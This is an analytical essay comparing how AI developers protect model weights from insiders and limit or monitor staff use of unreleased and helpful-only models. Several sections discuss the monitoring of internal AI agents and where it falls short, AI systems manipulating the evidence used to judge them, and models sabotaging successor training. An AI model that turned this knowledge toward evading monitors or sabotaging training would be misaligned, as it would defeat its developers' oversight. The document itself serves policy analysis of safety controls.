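Before 2026, Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that reached certain capability thresholds needed the ASL-3 security standard, which required the weights to be "highly protected" against most attackers. In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, these attackers included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excluded states that target it specifically, as well as about ten non-state groups with comparable abilities.

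The standard set a goal but left Anthropic to choose most of the measures for meeting it. Anthropic expected to need a combination of measures, including "weight access minimization and monitoring", but it didn't limit how many people could have access or how long their permissions could last. The only staffing figure was for security, where Anthropic expected 5–10% of employees to work. When it activated the standard, it reported 5.2%.

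Anthropic was unusually specific about what it had to do if it couldn't meet the standard for a model that required it. It first had to use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If that also failed, it had to delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any comparable or more capable model until the security was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the stronger steps.

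Anthropic's non-binding plan from October 2024 was more detailed. Anthropic planned to remove permanent high-level access to the weights. Staff would instead get temporary access, with only the permissions they needed, after a hardware check, a written justification and another employee's approval. The two-party control that Anthropic described seven months later closely matches this part of the plan.

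Anthropic's plan also covered training techniques and the settings used in training. The company intended to have several clearance levels, with specific permissions for each role, and to separate different kinds of sensitive material so that one breach wouldn't expose everything. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later pointed out that know-how can't be locked away as a single file. Some of it can leak in a brief conversation, which neither an expiring permission nor a limit on outgoing data would prevent.

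For detection, Anthropic planned to check access to the weights manually as well as automatically, plant fake weights that would expose anyone who tried to open them, and encourage employees to report insider risks. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic said it was using decoys and automated alerts. It also extended the controls to outside companies that host its models, requiring equivalent protections, including role-based access and approval before anyone deploys a model. A cloud provider's technicians may be able to reach the weights even though they don't work for Anthropic.

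### The May 2025 exclusion of insiders

Earlier versions of the standard explicitly excluded from its scope only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

A footnote in version 2.2 defines a sophisticated insider as one who has permanent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. All other insiders are basic. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so a skilled hacker in the sales department who has no such access and can't request it counts as basic. The standard covered basic insiders but not sophisticated ones.

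Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For the weapons threshold, it argued that a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards generally, was more likely to lead to mass misuse than a theft by one of the few employees capable of stealing the weights. For the threshold of AI able to automate an entry-level researcher's job, it expected the main danger to be the AI sabotaging the company from inside, which generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights.

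In its argument about weapons, Anthropic compares how likely jailbreaks and insider leaks are but leaves out how long their effects last. Anthropic can close a jailbreak after discovering it, but it can't recall leaked weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a universal jailbreak is ten times as likely as an insider theft that ends in a public leak, that Anthropic closes a jailbreak in two weeks, and that leaked weights remain dangerous for two years, or 104 weeks. Multiplying relative likelihood by weeks of danger gives 20 for the jailbreak and 104 for the leak, so the leak would create about five times as much exposure. If insider leaks are a thousand times rarer than jailbreaks, Anthropic's conclusion holds easily. Anthropic didn't publish an estimate of either probability.

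Anthropic's own report from later that month makes the argument harder to accept. In it, Anthropic explained that stolen weights would allow the long, unrestricted, harmful conversations that were central to its threat model. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked by 2024. But a thief might sell the weights to one buyer and never post them online, and Anthropic is right that this wouldn't arm a large number of people.

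The exclusion also conflicts with the part of the standard that covers criminals. The standard is supposed to stop criminal groups, but such a group could bribe or threaten an engineer whom the standard isn't supposed to stop. Once the engineer cooperates, the theft is the same whether the company classifies it as an attack by criminals or by an insider. RAND lists bribery and extortion among the ways to steal weights, and Anthropic's own list of attacks includes coercing employees.

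Anthropic's argument about automated research is stronger when the concern is sabotage, since a model can corrupt its successor's training without its weights being stolen. Oddly, though, the same policy required at that threshold the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent the theft of weights. If theft matters enough to require the standard, theft by the people with the most direct access to the weights should matter too. Google's framework, discussed below, treats the theft of a model that speeds up research as a serious danger in itself.

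The best defence of the exclusion is that Anthropic had to show that it met the standard, and it is very hard to show that a company is safe from people whose job is to handle the weights. If the standard had claimed such protection, the claim might have been false. Anthropic kept its controls on these employees, including two-party control, and when it announced its ASL-3 protections it said it would continue to improve its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats". The exclusion reduced how much those controls had to achieve before Anthropic could say it had met its standard.

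Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), eight days after it narrowed the standard. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the earlier version. It applied the protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. But a company that narrows its own standard just before announcing that it has met it should expect suspicion, and a published estimate of the insider risk would have helped to allay it.

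### What version 3.4 keeps

The current policy no longer contains the text of the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic instead promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, though it warns that "specifics may change", and says it will publish updates in its Risk Reports. The policy links the phrase "ASL-3 protections" to the May 2025 announcement, where Anthropic mentioned more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to the weights.

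This makes two-party control part of the minimum that Anthropic has promised to keep, though Anthropic could replace it with something it judged equally robust. The minimum was set after the insider exclusion, so a promise to keep protections as strong as ASL-3 doesn't cover withstanding the employees who can request the weights. Anthropic no longer has a duty to delete weights it can't protect. It has promised to delay development in some situations that depend on its competitors, but inadequate security alone doesn't trigger a delay.

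Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are much more demanding than its own plans. For AI that could replace scarce experts in creating new chemical or biological weapons, it thinks developers would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, and it recommends the same for AI that automates research. For its own models that reach the weapons threshold, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. RAND's level 4 is meant to stop leading state-backed groups, but Anthropic did not design ASL-3 to stop states that specifically target it. For automated research, it also plans "moonshot" projects to find unusual ways to protect its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. These projects may produce better security than any current control, but they are a weaker basis for trust than controls that already work.

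### OpenAI's rows on weights and insiders

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers access to model weights in a few lines, under headings that follow security measures in a European code of practice. In the row on unreleased weights, OpenAI lists encryption "at rest and in transit", continuous monitoring and access controls, and gives multi-factor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logging as examples. It also inspects the buildings that house the computers and limits physical access to them.

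Encryption at rest protects a stored file, and encryption in transit protects it as it moves between machines. Neither stops an employee who is entitled to the decrypted file, so the approval and the logs matter more against insiders. The weights are normally unencrypted in a chip's memory while the model runs. Confidential computing, a hardware technique for protecting data in use, would address this. RAND includes it at level 4, but OpenAI's row doesn't list it.

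According to the row on insider threats, OpenAI screens its employees and contractors, trains them regularly and monitors internal activity for anything unusual. It also runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing data by default. This restriction helps prevent insider theft because it doesn't depend on identifying the dishonest employee, and it also restricts the model itself.

OpenAI doesn't say which insiders these measures should be able to stop, so its framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's exclusion, but that doesn't make OpenAI's commitment stronger. Anthropic's standard was precise enough to show which insiders it left out, while OpenAI's list would still be accurate if its controls stopped only careless employees. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so it may well have stronger measures that it doesn't mention. The row also omits how many people can approve access, how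 long a permission lasts and whether every request needs approval.

The security controls in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework apply during development once a model reaches High capability, whereas the Governance Framework's list has no such threshold. The Preparedness Framework also uses firmer wording, introducing its controls with "We will require", though only in an appendix of illustrative safeguards. The two documents give good reason to think that OpenAI limits access to its most dangerous weights by job and by approval, but they don't give enough detail for anyone to identify a breach.

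### Google's levels and Security Level 2+

Google is the only one of the three companies that assigns a RAND-style security level to each of its main capability thresholds.

| Capability that triggers the level | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
| Significant help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation on a large scale | 2+ |
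| AI progress substantially faster than historical rates because of the model | 3 |
| Full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI | 4 |

Google DeepMind introduced security level 2+ in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, earlier versions recommended RAND's level 2 for the misuse thresholds, and that level doesn't cover insiders. Google describes 2+ as level 2 with additional measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Its examples include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access, tests that simulate highly capable attackers, a search of the training data for signs of tampering, and a response team available day and night.

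This is an improvement, and it came a year after Anthropic moved its own standard in the opposite direction. But Google says the measures "may include" these examples, so it could leave any of them out. The examples aimed at insiders involve vetting and monitoring people, and none reduces the number of people who can reach the weights. Google mentions measures to "prevent unilateral access", the purpose of two-party control, only at level 3, and only as something that level may include. Google may well require a second approval for all its models already, since it says its security commonly exceeds the recommended levels, but the framework doesn't commit it to doing so for a model that is dangerous only because it can help build weapons.

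Google says it stops at 2+ for weapons because the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources, and it thinks they are unlikely to be capable of a theft at the level of RAND's third group. This reasoning has the same weakness as Anthropic's argument about insiders, because the thief and the eventual user can be different people. A skilled criminal or a disgruntled engineer could steal the weights and post them publicly. Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging, which makes the modest level harder to justify.

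Google accepts that well-resourced states might want model weights for cyberattacks. It still recommends security level 2+, because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to reduce the harm, and because stronger security would slow innovation. People who are less optimistic about defenders could reasonably reject that trade-off.

Google takes theft much more seriously for models that speed up AI research. It argues that a thief could use one to build still more powerful models, and that this might lastingly affect society's ability to govern AI. It stops at level 3 for these models because it expects most of the speed-up to come from combining them with a company's working systems, which makes the weights alone less valuable. Level 4 applies once a model can fully automate AI research. Google accepts substantial harm to innovation at that level, but says the whole industry must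 adopt it.

Google can depart from these recommended levels in two ways. It can decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. For unreleased models, the comparison with other companies is the more worrying of the two, because if every company measured its security against its competitors', they could all stay below the recommended level.

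### The three companies compared

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose access does the control limit? | Any employee who needs the weights; hosting partners must have equivalent controls | Not stated for the weights; screening covers employees and contractors | Staff with "sensitive access", through background checks; limits on acting alone may begin at level 3 |
| Is there a maximum number of people? | No | No | No |
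| Does it cover insiders? | The ASL-3 standard covered only those who couldn't request access; two-party control applies to the others | Yes, but without saying which insiders it should stop | Yes, from level 2+ upwards, through optional examples |
| Does the company promise it? | It promises protections as strong as ASL-3, but can change individual controls | It describes current controls in one document; "We will require" in an illustrative appendix of the other | It recommends a level, with exceptions |

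Anthropic explains most clearly how an employee gets access, and it makes the firmest promise of the three not to weaken its protections. It is also the only company that has said explicitly and publicly which of its employees its security standard was not meant to stop. Google does the best job of linking a model's dangerous abilities to the level of security it should have, but leaves itself the most room to depart from those levels. OpenAI lists sensible controls, but its main weakness is that a reader can't tell how strictly it applies any of them.

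None of the companies publishes a maximum number of people who can reach the weights. The only headcount for access to sensitive material in Anthropic's current policy is a minimum of 200 employees who must receive the unredacted Risk Report. Anthropic narrowed that group in July 2026 from all staff with regular clearance, partly because the company was growing and some of the information needed to be kept to fewer people. These reasons for limiting access apply even more strongly to the weights.

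A company with a system of temporary permissions could truthfully report that nobody has permanent access to the weights even if 3,000 employees may request temporary access. More informative figures would be how many people may request access, how many may approve a request, and how many requests the company grants in a month. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the number of people with access has to fall to the low tens, but these figures would help readers judge whether a company was anywhere near that number.

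## Limits on who can use the model, and monitoring of that use

Controls on the weights do little to stop a staff member from misusing a model without copying it. Suppose a contractor with permission to test an unreleased model asks it how to grow and stabilise a dangerous virus, then takes the answers home. She never requests the weights, so rules requiring approval for such requests don't apply. If outgoing data were limited to one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte set of weights would take 23 days to send, but 15,000 words of answers, about 100 kilobytes, would take a tenth of a second. She could also copy the answers out by hand.

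A company that wants to prevent staff from misusing an unreleased model can let fewer people use it, restrict what they may use it for, or block dangerous answers as it does for customers. It can also let staff use the model and review records of that use for signs of misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both come to rely more on such records, but it is hard to judge how far they can replace the other measures.

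### What staff can get that customers can't

A customer who asked a released model the contractor's questions would normally face two protections. The company has trained the model to refuse such questions, and it runs classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Employees may work with a model that has only one of these protections, or neither.

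Sometimes the company deliberately removes a model's refusals, as in the helpful-only versions that its testers run. Researchers who build classifiers also use these versions, because they need examples of the answers the classifiers should block, and a model that refuses won't write them.

But staff can encounter an unrestricted model that no one set out to make. Every new model goes through a period when its safety training is unfinished. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives this as a reason for its stricter controls during research, when staff handle models that haven't yet had the safety training and reviews required for release. Staff may also use a finished model through an internal program that has no classifiers. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility when it asks developers to account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces" (the apps and interfaces that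 customers use).

How much this matters depends on the model. The helpful-only version of a weak model may add little to what a search engine provides. Access to a model that has reached the companies' weapons thresholds matters more, because those thresholds describe help for people who are not specialists. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate STEM degree. A large share of an AI company's technical staff would fit that description. Most are trustworthy, and the company has interviewed them and checked their backgrounds, but the threshold concerns what people could do with the model's help, which is the same for these staff as for the customers the company worries about.

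### Anthropic's earlier rule for employees

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, divided the company's safeguards into Security Standards, which protected the weights, and Deployment Standards, which were meant to make the use of its models safe. Anthropic applied the Deployment Standards to both customers and "internal users (i.e., our employees)".

A model that reached the weapons threshold had to meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Because the definition included employees, the safeguards in principle had to withstand a malicious tester too. Anthropic could still give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, provided that other controls, such as a combination of user vetting, access controls and monitoring, gave the same assurance. For a helpful-only model inside the company, the rule therefore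 amounted to access controls and monitoring.

Before deploying a model, Anthropic also had to determine whether the model had crossed the threshold. If it couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to apply the stricter rule, as though the model had crossed it.

The rule applied only to the weapons threshold, though. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic required at least the Security Standard and expected to also require a strong case that the model wasn't pursuing goals of its own. For advanced cyber abilities, it promised only to consider tiered access. The rule also let Anthropic decide which employees counted as trusted and how closely to monitor them. Outsiders could not have confirmed that Anthropic was following the rule.

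### Usage policy for the industry, logs for Anthropic

In the automated-research row of version 3.4, Anthropic recommends a much stronger standard than the old rule, but only for the industry as a whole. At that threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" won't become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require an internal usage policy, which sets rules for what staff may do with the company's models, and compartments, controls or monitoring strong enough to stop anyone from getting round those rules, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers.

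A rule written with the chief executive in mind makes sense because a chief executive who wanted something terrible done has always needed other people to do it, and they could refuse or tell someone. A model that can replace the research staff, in a version that doesn't refuse, removes that obstacle. It would do the same for a handful of engineers with enough permissions to alter the model, a case Anthropic also mentions.

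Anthropic's recommendation lists compartmentalisation, "controls and/or monitoring", so a developer could follow it mostly by monitoring its staff. In the row on misaligned systems, Anthropic similarly suggests "monitoring and/or restricting" how a company's own staff use AI. Anthropic does not say in either place that restriction is better than monitoring, even as an ideal.

Anthropic aims to keep central records of all critical activities in its internal AI development, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It would then use AI to search the records for security threats, for worrying behaviour by insiders (AI systems as well as people), and for training data or methods that conflict with its constitution, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. It plans to publish the status of this work and any noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports.

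| | Version 2 (October 2024) | Version 3.4, Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.4, industry recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders covered | Employees, as "internal users" | People and AI systems | Employees and contractors up to the chief executive |
| Capability concerned | Help with weapons | Automated research | Automated research |
| Main measure | Safeguards that withstand misuse; access controls and monitoring for trusted users | Central logs of critical development work, which AI analyses | A usage policy, backed by compartments, controls or monitoring |
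| Strength | Commitment | Plan | Recommendation |

Anthropic gained a good deal from this change. Logs record what people with access do, and an access list can't protect a company from those people. The logs would also cover conduct that the old rule hardly addressed, such as an engineer sabotaging the next model by quietly changing its data, without misusing the current one. Treating the AI as a possible insider is also an improvement, especially when AI writes most of the code. The public should also learn something about the results, whereas under version 2 Anthropic had made no particular promise to report on how its employees used models.

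Anthropic's framework no longer includes a condition that had to be met before staff could start using a model. Its logging plan doesn't stop anyone from using a model. The plan concerns "critical AI-development activities", a term Anthropic doesn't define in the table, so it is unclear whether the plan covers a contractor's conversation about viruses with a helpful-only model. Such a conversation might count as safety testing, and therefore as development.

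The table's rows on weapons also no longer cover an employee or contractor who uses internal access to ask a model about weapons. In those rows, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against misuse of "product surfaces" and theft of the weights, and such a person does neither. The industry recommendations include malicious insiders only in the row on automated research, which applies at a much higher level of ability than the one at which a model first helps a novice with a known pathogen. A little of the old rule survives, because the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic has promised to maintain include access controls for trusted users exempt from its classifiers, and it could apply those controls to its own testers. But Anthropic no longer states plainly in the table that employees are among these users.

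Anthropic's plan also depends on AI to read the logs, which is in tension with its own advice. In the recommendation beside the plan, Anthropic warns that AI systems at this level of ability may be able to manipulate the evidence people use to judge them, and that analysts should consider whether much of the key evidence is suspect. AI review is still useful, because no human team could read everything and an AI reviewer can catch a dishonest engineer. But the plan protects better against people than against the AI systems it also lists as insiders, so humans would have to check some of the logs.

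### OpenAI's row on interface access

OpenAI limits access to unreleased models without waiting for them to reach a capability threshold. Under the security table of its Frontier Governance Framework, only authorised personnel get interface access, and OpenAI regularly reviews the access controls. It also limits the rate of access and makes that access subject to monitoring. The passage ends with the weaker statement that "provisioning of access may be monitored and logged".

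In OpenAI's statement, the word "may" applies only to provisioning, which means granting someone access to a model. OpenAI is firmer about use, which it describes as "subject to monitoring", although that phrase could mean either that it monitors all use or that it reserves the right to.

OpenAI's weaker commitment, on logging grants of access, matters more than it seems to. If OpenAI discovered that an employee had misused a model, it would want to know how she got access, who approved it and what reason she gave. A record of her conversations wouldn't show any of this. Employees are granted access much less often than they use it, so a complete log would take little effort to keep, and it's unclear why OpenAI left it optional. The most likely explanation is that it grants access through several systems and didn't want to describe them all as uniform.

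The row seems intended to prevent theft more than misuse, because its heading refers to interface access to "unreleased model parameters", meaning the weights. Rate limits suit that purpose well. Under a hypothetical limit of 500 requests a day, someone who wanted to imitate the model by collecting a million of its answers would need 2,000 days, more than five years. The contractor needs perhaps forty answers and could get them all on the first day.

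OpenAI doesn't set out what authorised personnel may use the model for, or distinguish an ordinary internal version from a helpful-only one. The row would let OpenAI authorise 50 people or all of its employees. On the yardstick for access provisions, it is close to the invented clause about authorised staff and regular review, because it is partly specific and an outsider can't check it. Its advantage over Anthropic's recommendation is that it already applies to every unreleased model the framework covers, and OpenAI presents it as current practice.

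### What OpenAI added in November

*Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes four kinds of protection that OpenAI combines: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, using classifiers to block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. When staff start to use the model in their ordinary work, OpenAI removes most of the isolation and relies on the other three.

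EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. Tools let a model act, for example by running code or sending a message, so this covers the cases in which the model itself could do damage. It may not cover the contractor, because asking a question and reading the answer requires no tools. But 日本時事新聞 describes a broader rule for the internal stage, under which OpenAI monitors all use of its frontier models, which would include conversations without tools.

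The change to the classifiers matters more for an employee intent on misuse. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI runs the classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons on its internal deployments in the same configuration as for the public. An engineer who put the contractor's questions to the staff version of ChatGPT should therefore be blocked just as a customer would be. This is better than monitoring alone because the engineer never sees the answer, and it barely affects most staff because hardly anyone at a software company needs help with a virus.

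However, the classifiers apply at the internal-deployment stage, and OpenAI describes isolation and monitoring as the main protections during research. Researchers are the people most likely to have a model without refusals. The classifiers, which are the best protection against an insider's questions, therefore cover the staff who use the more restricted version of the model.

OpenAI also generally requires staff who use Codex, its coding tool, to run Auto-Review, which looks for risky actions and sends them back to the user. This protects an honest engineer from rash actions by the model, but does little to stop a dishonest engineer, since she decides whether the actions go ahead.

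None of this limits how many staff can use a model. OpenAI wants wide use partly because employees are in effect the last testers before it decides on release, and a small group would be a worse test of how the model behaves in real work. OpenAI monitors especially for a model moving data out of the company or sending confidential material to an unapproved destination. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI examines the alerts from internal use before it releases a model.

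If OpenAI authorised every employee after the November tests, both documents would still be accurate. This might surprise a reader of the May document who pictured a short list of approved people.

### Google and ordinary staff use

Google's framework has no rule about what ordinary staff may do with an unreleased model. The closest passage exempts internal deployment from the misuse safeguards and relies on ordinary controls such as access restrictions. The framework doesn't describe those restrictions, tie them to a model's abilities or commit Google to a minimum level of restriction.

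Google's approval rule for "high-risk" internal use addresses the model's own behaviour. If the contractor worked at Google, the framework would not specifically require the company to stop her, although Google's ordinary security team might well do so.

Google's position has some merit, since it has long had to protect valuable secrets from its own staff and may have stricter internal rules than either competitor. But the exemption depends entirely on those rules, which Google could state in a paragraph.

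### Limits on purpose as well as on people

Industries that handle dangerous things usually treat access and use as separate questions. Regulators of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides ask for risk evaluations and safety information, and they also limit who inside an organisation may access the material and what they may do with it. In the United States, scientists need federal approval, after a security check, to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and their laboratories must also record who enters the rooms where these are kept.

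A similar rule for AI models would specify which roles may use each version of a model, for what purposes, and until what date. A safety tester could question the helpful-only version about pathogens for a particular evaluation, but would need new permission to do so for anything else. An engineer could use the ordinary internal version for any work task. An independent person or committee outside the team requesting the model would approve exceptions.

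The three companies' published rules cover only parts of this. OpenAI's include both the list of people and monitoring. Anthropic recommends but does not require a usage policy, the only one of these provisions that would govern the purposes of use in general. Google mentions access restrictions without describing them. The only firm limit on the purpose of use is Anthropic's 14-day wait before capabilities research, which would not have affected the contractor.

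The comparison with pathogens is limited because few people have any reason to enter a pathogen lab, while thousands of employees have a good reason to use their company's best model every day, mostly for coding. Requiring each of them to apply for approval would be out of proportion to the risk from the ordinary version, especially where the classifiers are running. The requirement would be much less burdensome for the helpful-only version, which few people need.

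### Whether monitoring can replace restriction

Monitoring avoids the main drawback of restricting access, which is that researchers have to work with weaker models. It can also catch behaviour that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new model internally saw failures that the company's tests had missed, so the company paused access and improved its safeguards.

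OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, and its experience supports that. But it describes its internal use of the model as limited and monitored. The limits kept the failures few, and the monitoring revealed them. OpenAI's experience is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but a weaker one for dropping limits on access.

Monitoring also covers the people who are allowed access. Someone must be able to run the helpful-only model, and an access list does not control what that person does with it. A log can show that a tester assigned to cybersecurity has been asking about biological viruses. Knowing that the log exists will also deter some people from misuse, though it will have less effect on someone who is about to leave the country, or on an outsider with a stolen account, whose activity would be logged under someone else's name.

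An objection to logging is that it records an act only after it has happened. How serious this is depends on whether the company can notice and respond before the act causes harm.

| What an insider does | How soon the harm may follow | What a review the next day could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model attack another company's network | Minutes | Help with the clean-up |
| Obtains instructions for a biological weapon | Weeks or months, while someone builds it | Identify her, and perhaps stop her, unless she has passed the text on |
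| Tampers with the training data for the next model | When the company trains or uses that model | Remove the data before it does damage |

The objection is strongest for cyberattacks. It is weakest for sabotage of a future model, which helps explain why Anthropic, whose plan is about AI development, favors logs. Weapons fall between the two. The company can't take back what the contractor has read, but she would still need materials, equipment and time, so a quick investigator could still stop her unless she has already sent the text to a stranger.

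OpenAI has been trying to shorten the delay in its monitoring. In March 2026, its system reviewed the work of internal coding agents after each session ended and passed suspicious cases to people, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). By August, it was halting flagged work if nobody cleared the alert within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. By the end of October, the monitoring covered training, evaluations, internal use and some outside deployments, according to webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026).

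Monitoring that can stop work is much closer to a restriction than a log that someone reads a week later. There is still a delay before the work stops, and a capable model with network access can do a lot in half an hour. In September, OpenAI's monitors detected a problem within minutes, but staff took hours to stop the work.

Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI puts the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A company short of computing power will always have a reason to cut back on monitoring, and outsiders would have trouble noticing if it did. Barring most staff from the helpful-only version takes almost no computing power.

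Restriction also makes monitoring easier. If 3,000 employees each sent a helpful-only model 50 requests a day, and a review wrongly flagged one request in a thousand, investigators would face 150 false alarms a day and would probably start clearing them without much thought. With 60 authorised users they would face three, and could call each person. A usage policy also helps, because investigators can compare the log with it. OpenAI's framework refers to monitoring for "anomalous activity", but a question about viruses that is routine for a biology tester would be anomalous for a sales manager. Unless the company has written down what each user is supposed to be doing, investigators have to guess which requests are anomalous.

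Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, takes for granted that companies should both limit access and monitor use. Nadella, who runs Microsoft, wants companies to treat AI models as they would any powerful insider, and lists practices that businesses have refined over decades: establish identity, limit privileges, log activity and create boundaries that contain the damage. He is writing mainly about models in the companies that buy them, and he has a commercial interest because Microsoft sells software for these controls. But the list describes ordinary practice fairly, since a bank that logs every transaction still restricts which staff can open the vault.

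Broad access with good monitoring therefore suits the ordinary internal version of a model, particularly if it has the public classifiers, because many people need that version and it refuses the worst requests. The companies' choice of broad access is poor for a helpful-only version of a model past a weapons or cyber threshold. Few people need that version, and any of them could do serious harm with it, so restricting it to a short list of users, with stated purposes and expiry dates, would disrupt little work. None of the main frameworks specifies who may run it.

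Senior managers are the hardest people to restrict or monitor, because they can usually add a name to an access list and the people who read the logs report to them. Of these provisions, only Anthropic's recommendation addresses this problem. To follow it, a company would have to give control of the list and the logs to someone the chief executive can't overrule or dismiss. Anthropic's own logging plan, as described in the table, doesn't name such a person.

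## What Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine companies besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that have published safety frameworks: Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared all twelve companies' frameworks on nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Limits on which staff may use a model are not among the nine, so a framework could cover every element and still let all employees use an unreleased model.

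Microsoft, Amazon and xAI come closest to describing who may access a model or its weights. Meta focuses more on tests, some of which could delay internal use.

### Microsoft names the teams

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) updates a version from a year earlier and shares its title with OpenAI's later document. Microsoft rates its most advanced models low, medium, high or critical for dangerous abilities such as helping with weapons, helping with cyberattacks and working autonomously. If a model rates high on any of them, its security has to protect against most cybercrime groups and against insider threats. Microsoft's examples of what this requires include limiting access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams.

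Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Microsoft names the teams that may access its model weights. Its clause should exclude some staff, such as product managers and sales engineers, but Microsoft doesn't define "core research", which could mean dozens of people or thousands. The engineers who run models for customers also have to handle the weights at some point, and they don't obviously belong to any of the named teams. Microsoft must either make exceptions for them or interpret "research" broadly.

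The limit can take effect fairly early, because a model rates high for autonomy if it can do a range of tasks that would take a person several days, or the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is much harder to reach.

Microsoft also tests early enough for the rating to matter before release. It runs a preliminary assessment during the main training run, again when that run ends, after the later stages of training and before deployment, and then at least every six months. A model that shows frontier abilities gets a deeper assessment, which produces the rating. Microsoft sets no deadline for this assessment, and until it is finished the model has only the baseline protection that applies to every model in the programme.

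Microsoft says its requirements for critical models "will likely include" hardened workstations with extra logging, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the devices or networks that hold the weights. RAND puts such hardware limits at level 4 of its security scale. Microsoft uses that scale as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights but doesn't say which level it aims for.

These commitments all concern the weights. Microsoft requires further review and safeguards before it deploys a model rated high or critical, but it doesn't say whether use by its own staff counts as deployment. An employee barred from the weights might therefore still be able to use the model through an internal tool.

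### Amazon's permission groups

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is undated, but it was out by March 2025, when METR published an earlier edition of its comparison that already covered twelve companies. Amazon's access rule doesn't depend on a capability threshold. Software engineers and data scientists must belong to the correct "Critical Permission Groups" to access or operate on "any model systems or data". They must also log in with a hardware security token from a company-managed device.

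Amazon's rule covers "any model systems," which should include the software through which staff run a model as well as its weights. The rule would therefore apply to the interface access that Microsoft leaves open.

Elsewhere in the document, Amazon explains how it manages permissions in general. Its software automatically updates a team's permission groups based on each person's job and whether they are on call. On a team of 200 engineers with eight on call, for example, only those eight might have the permissions needed to repair a live system, and they would lose them when their shift ended. Users must log in again with a hardware token at least once a day, and more sensitive operations require two people. Amazon also monitors staff access to sensitive material, including code and design documents, for unusual patterns.

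Amazon regularly audits access groups to check that "the smallest number of personnel" can carry out privileged operations. Few of these documents state an explicit aim of keeping that number low. But Amazon's statement covers production systems, the live services that customers depend on. An unreleased model may still be on a research cluster, where Amazon doesn't promise the same audit.

Amazon's least-privilege policy works best between teams. Engineers have no privileged access to services they neither build nor operate, so the warehouse software team, for example, has no such access to the AI models. Amazon says it narrows permissions further within each team but doesn't say how far, and members of the model team have the most opportunity to misuse an unreleased model.

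Amazon describes most of these controls as existing company-wide practice. They benefit from long use, because Amazon built them to protect a cloud business whose customers include governments and banks. But Amazon could change them without breaking a promise about AI.

Amazon's firm promises begin when a model crosses a critical threshold. Amazon will then add security measures to protect the weights and the guardrails, which are filters that stop a model from giving dangerous answers. Protecting the guardrails is sensible because an employee who can switch them off has no need to steal the model. Amazon also won't release the model publicly until it has adequate safeguards.

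A ban on public release does little to address the risk from one of Amazon's thresholds, AI that can fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models. Amazon would most obviously use such a model internally, and its framework has no rule against doing so before the safeguards are ready. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, and this advice fits Amazon at least as well.

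### xAI's roles and standards

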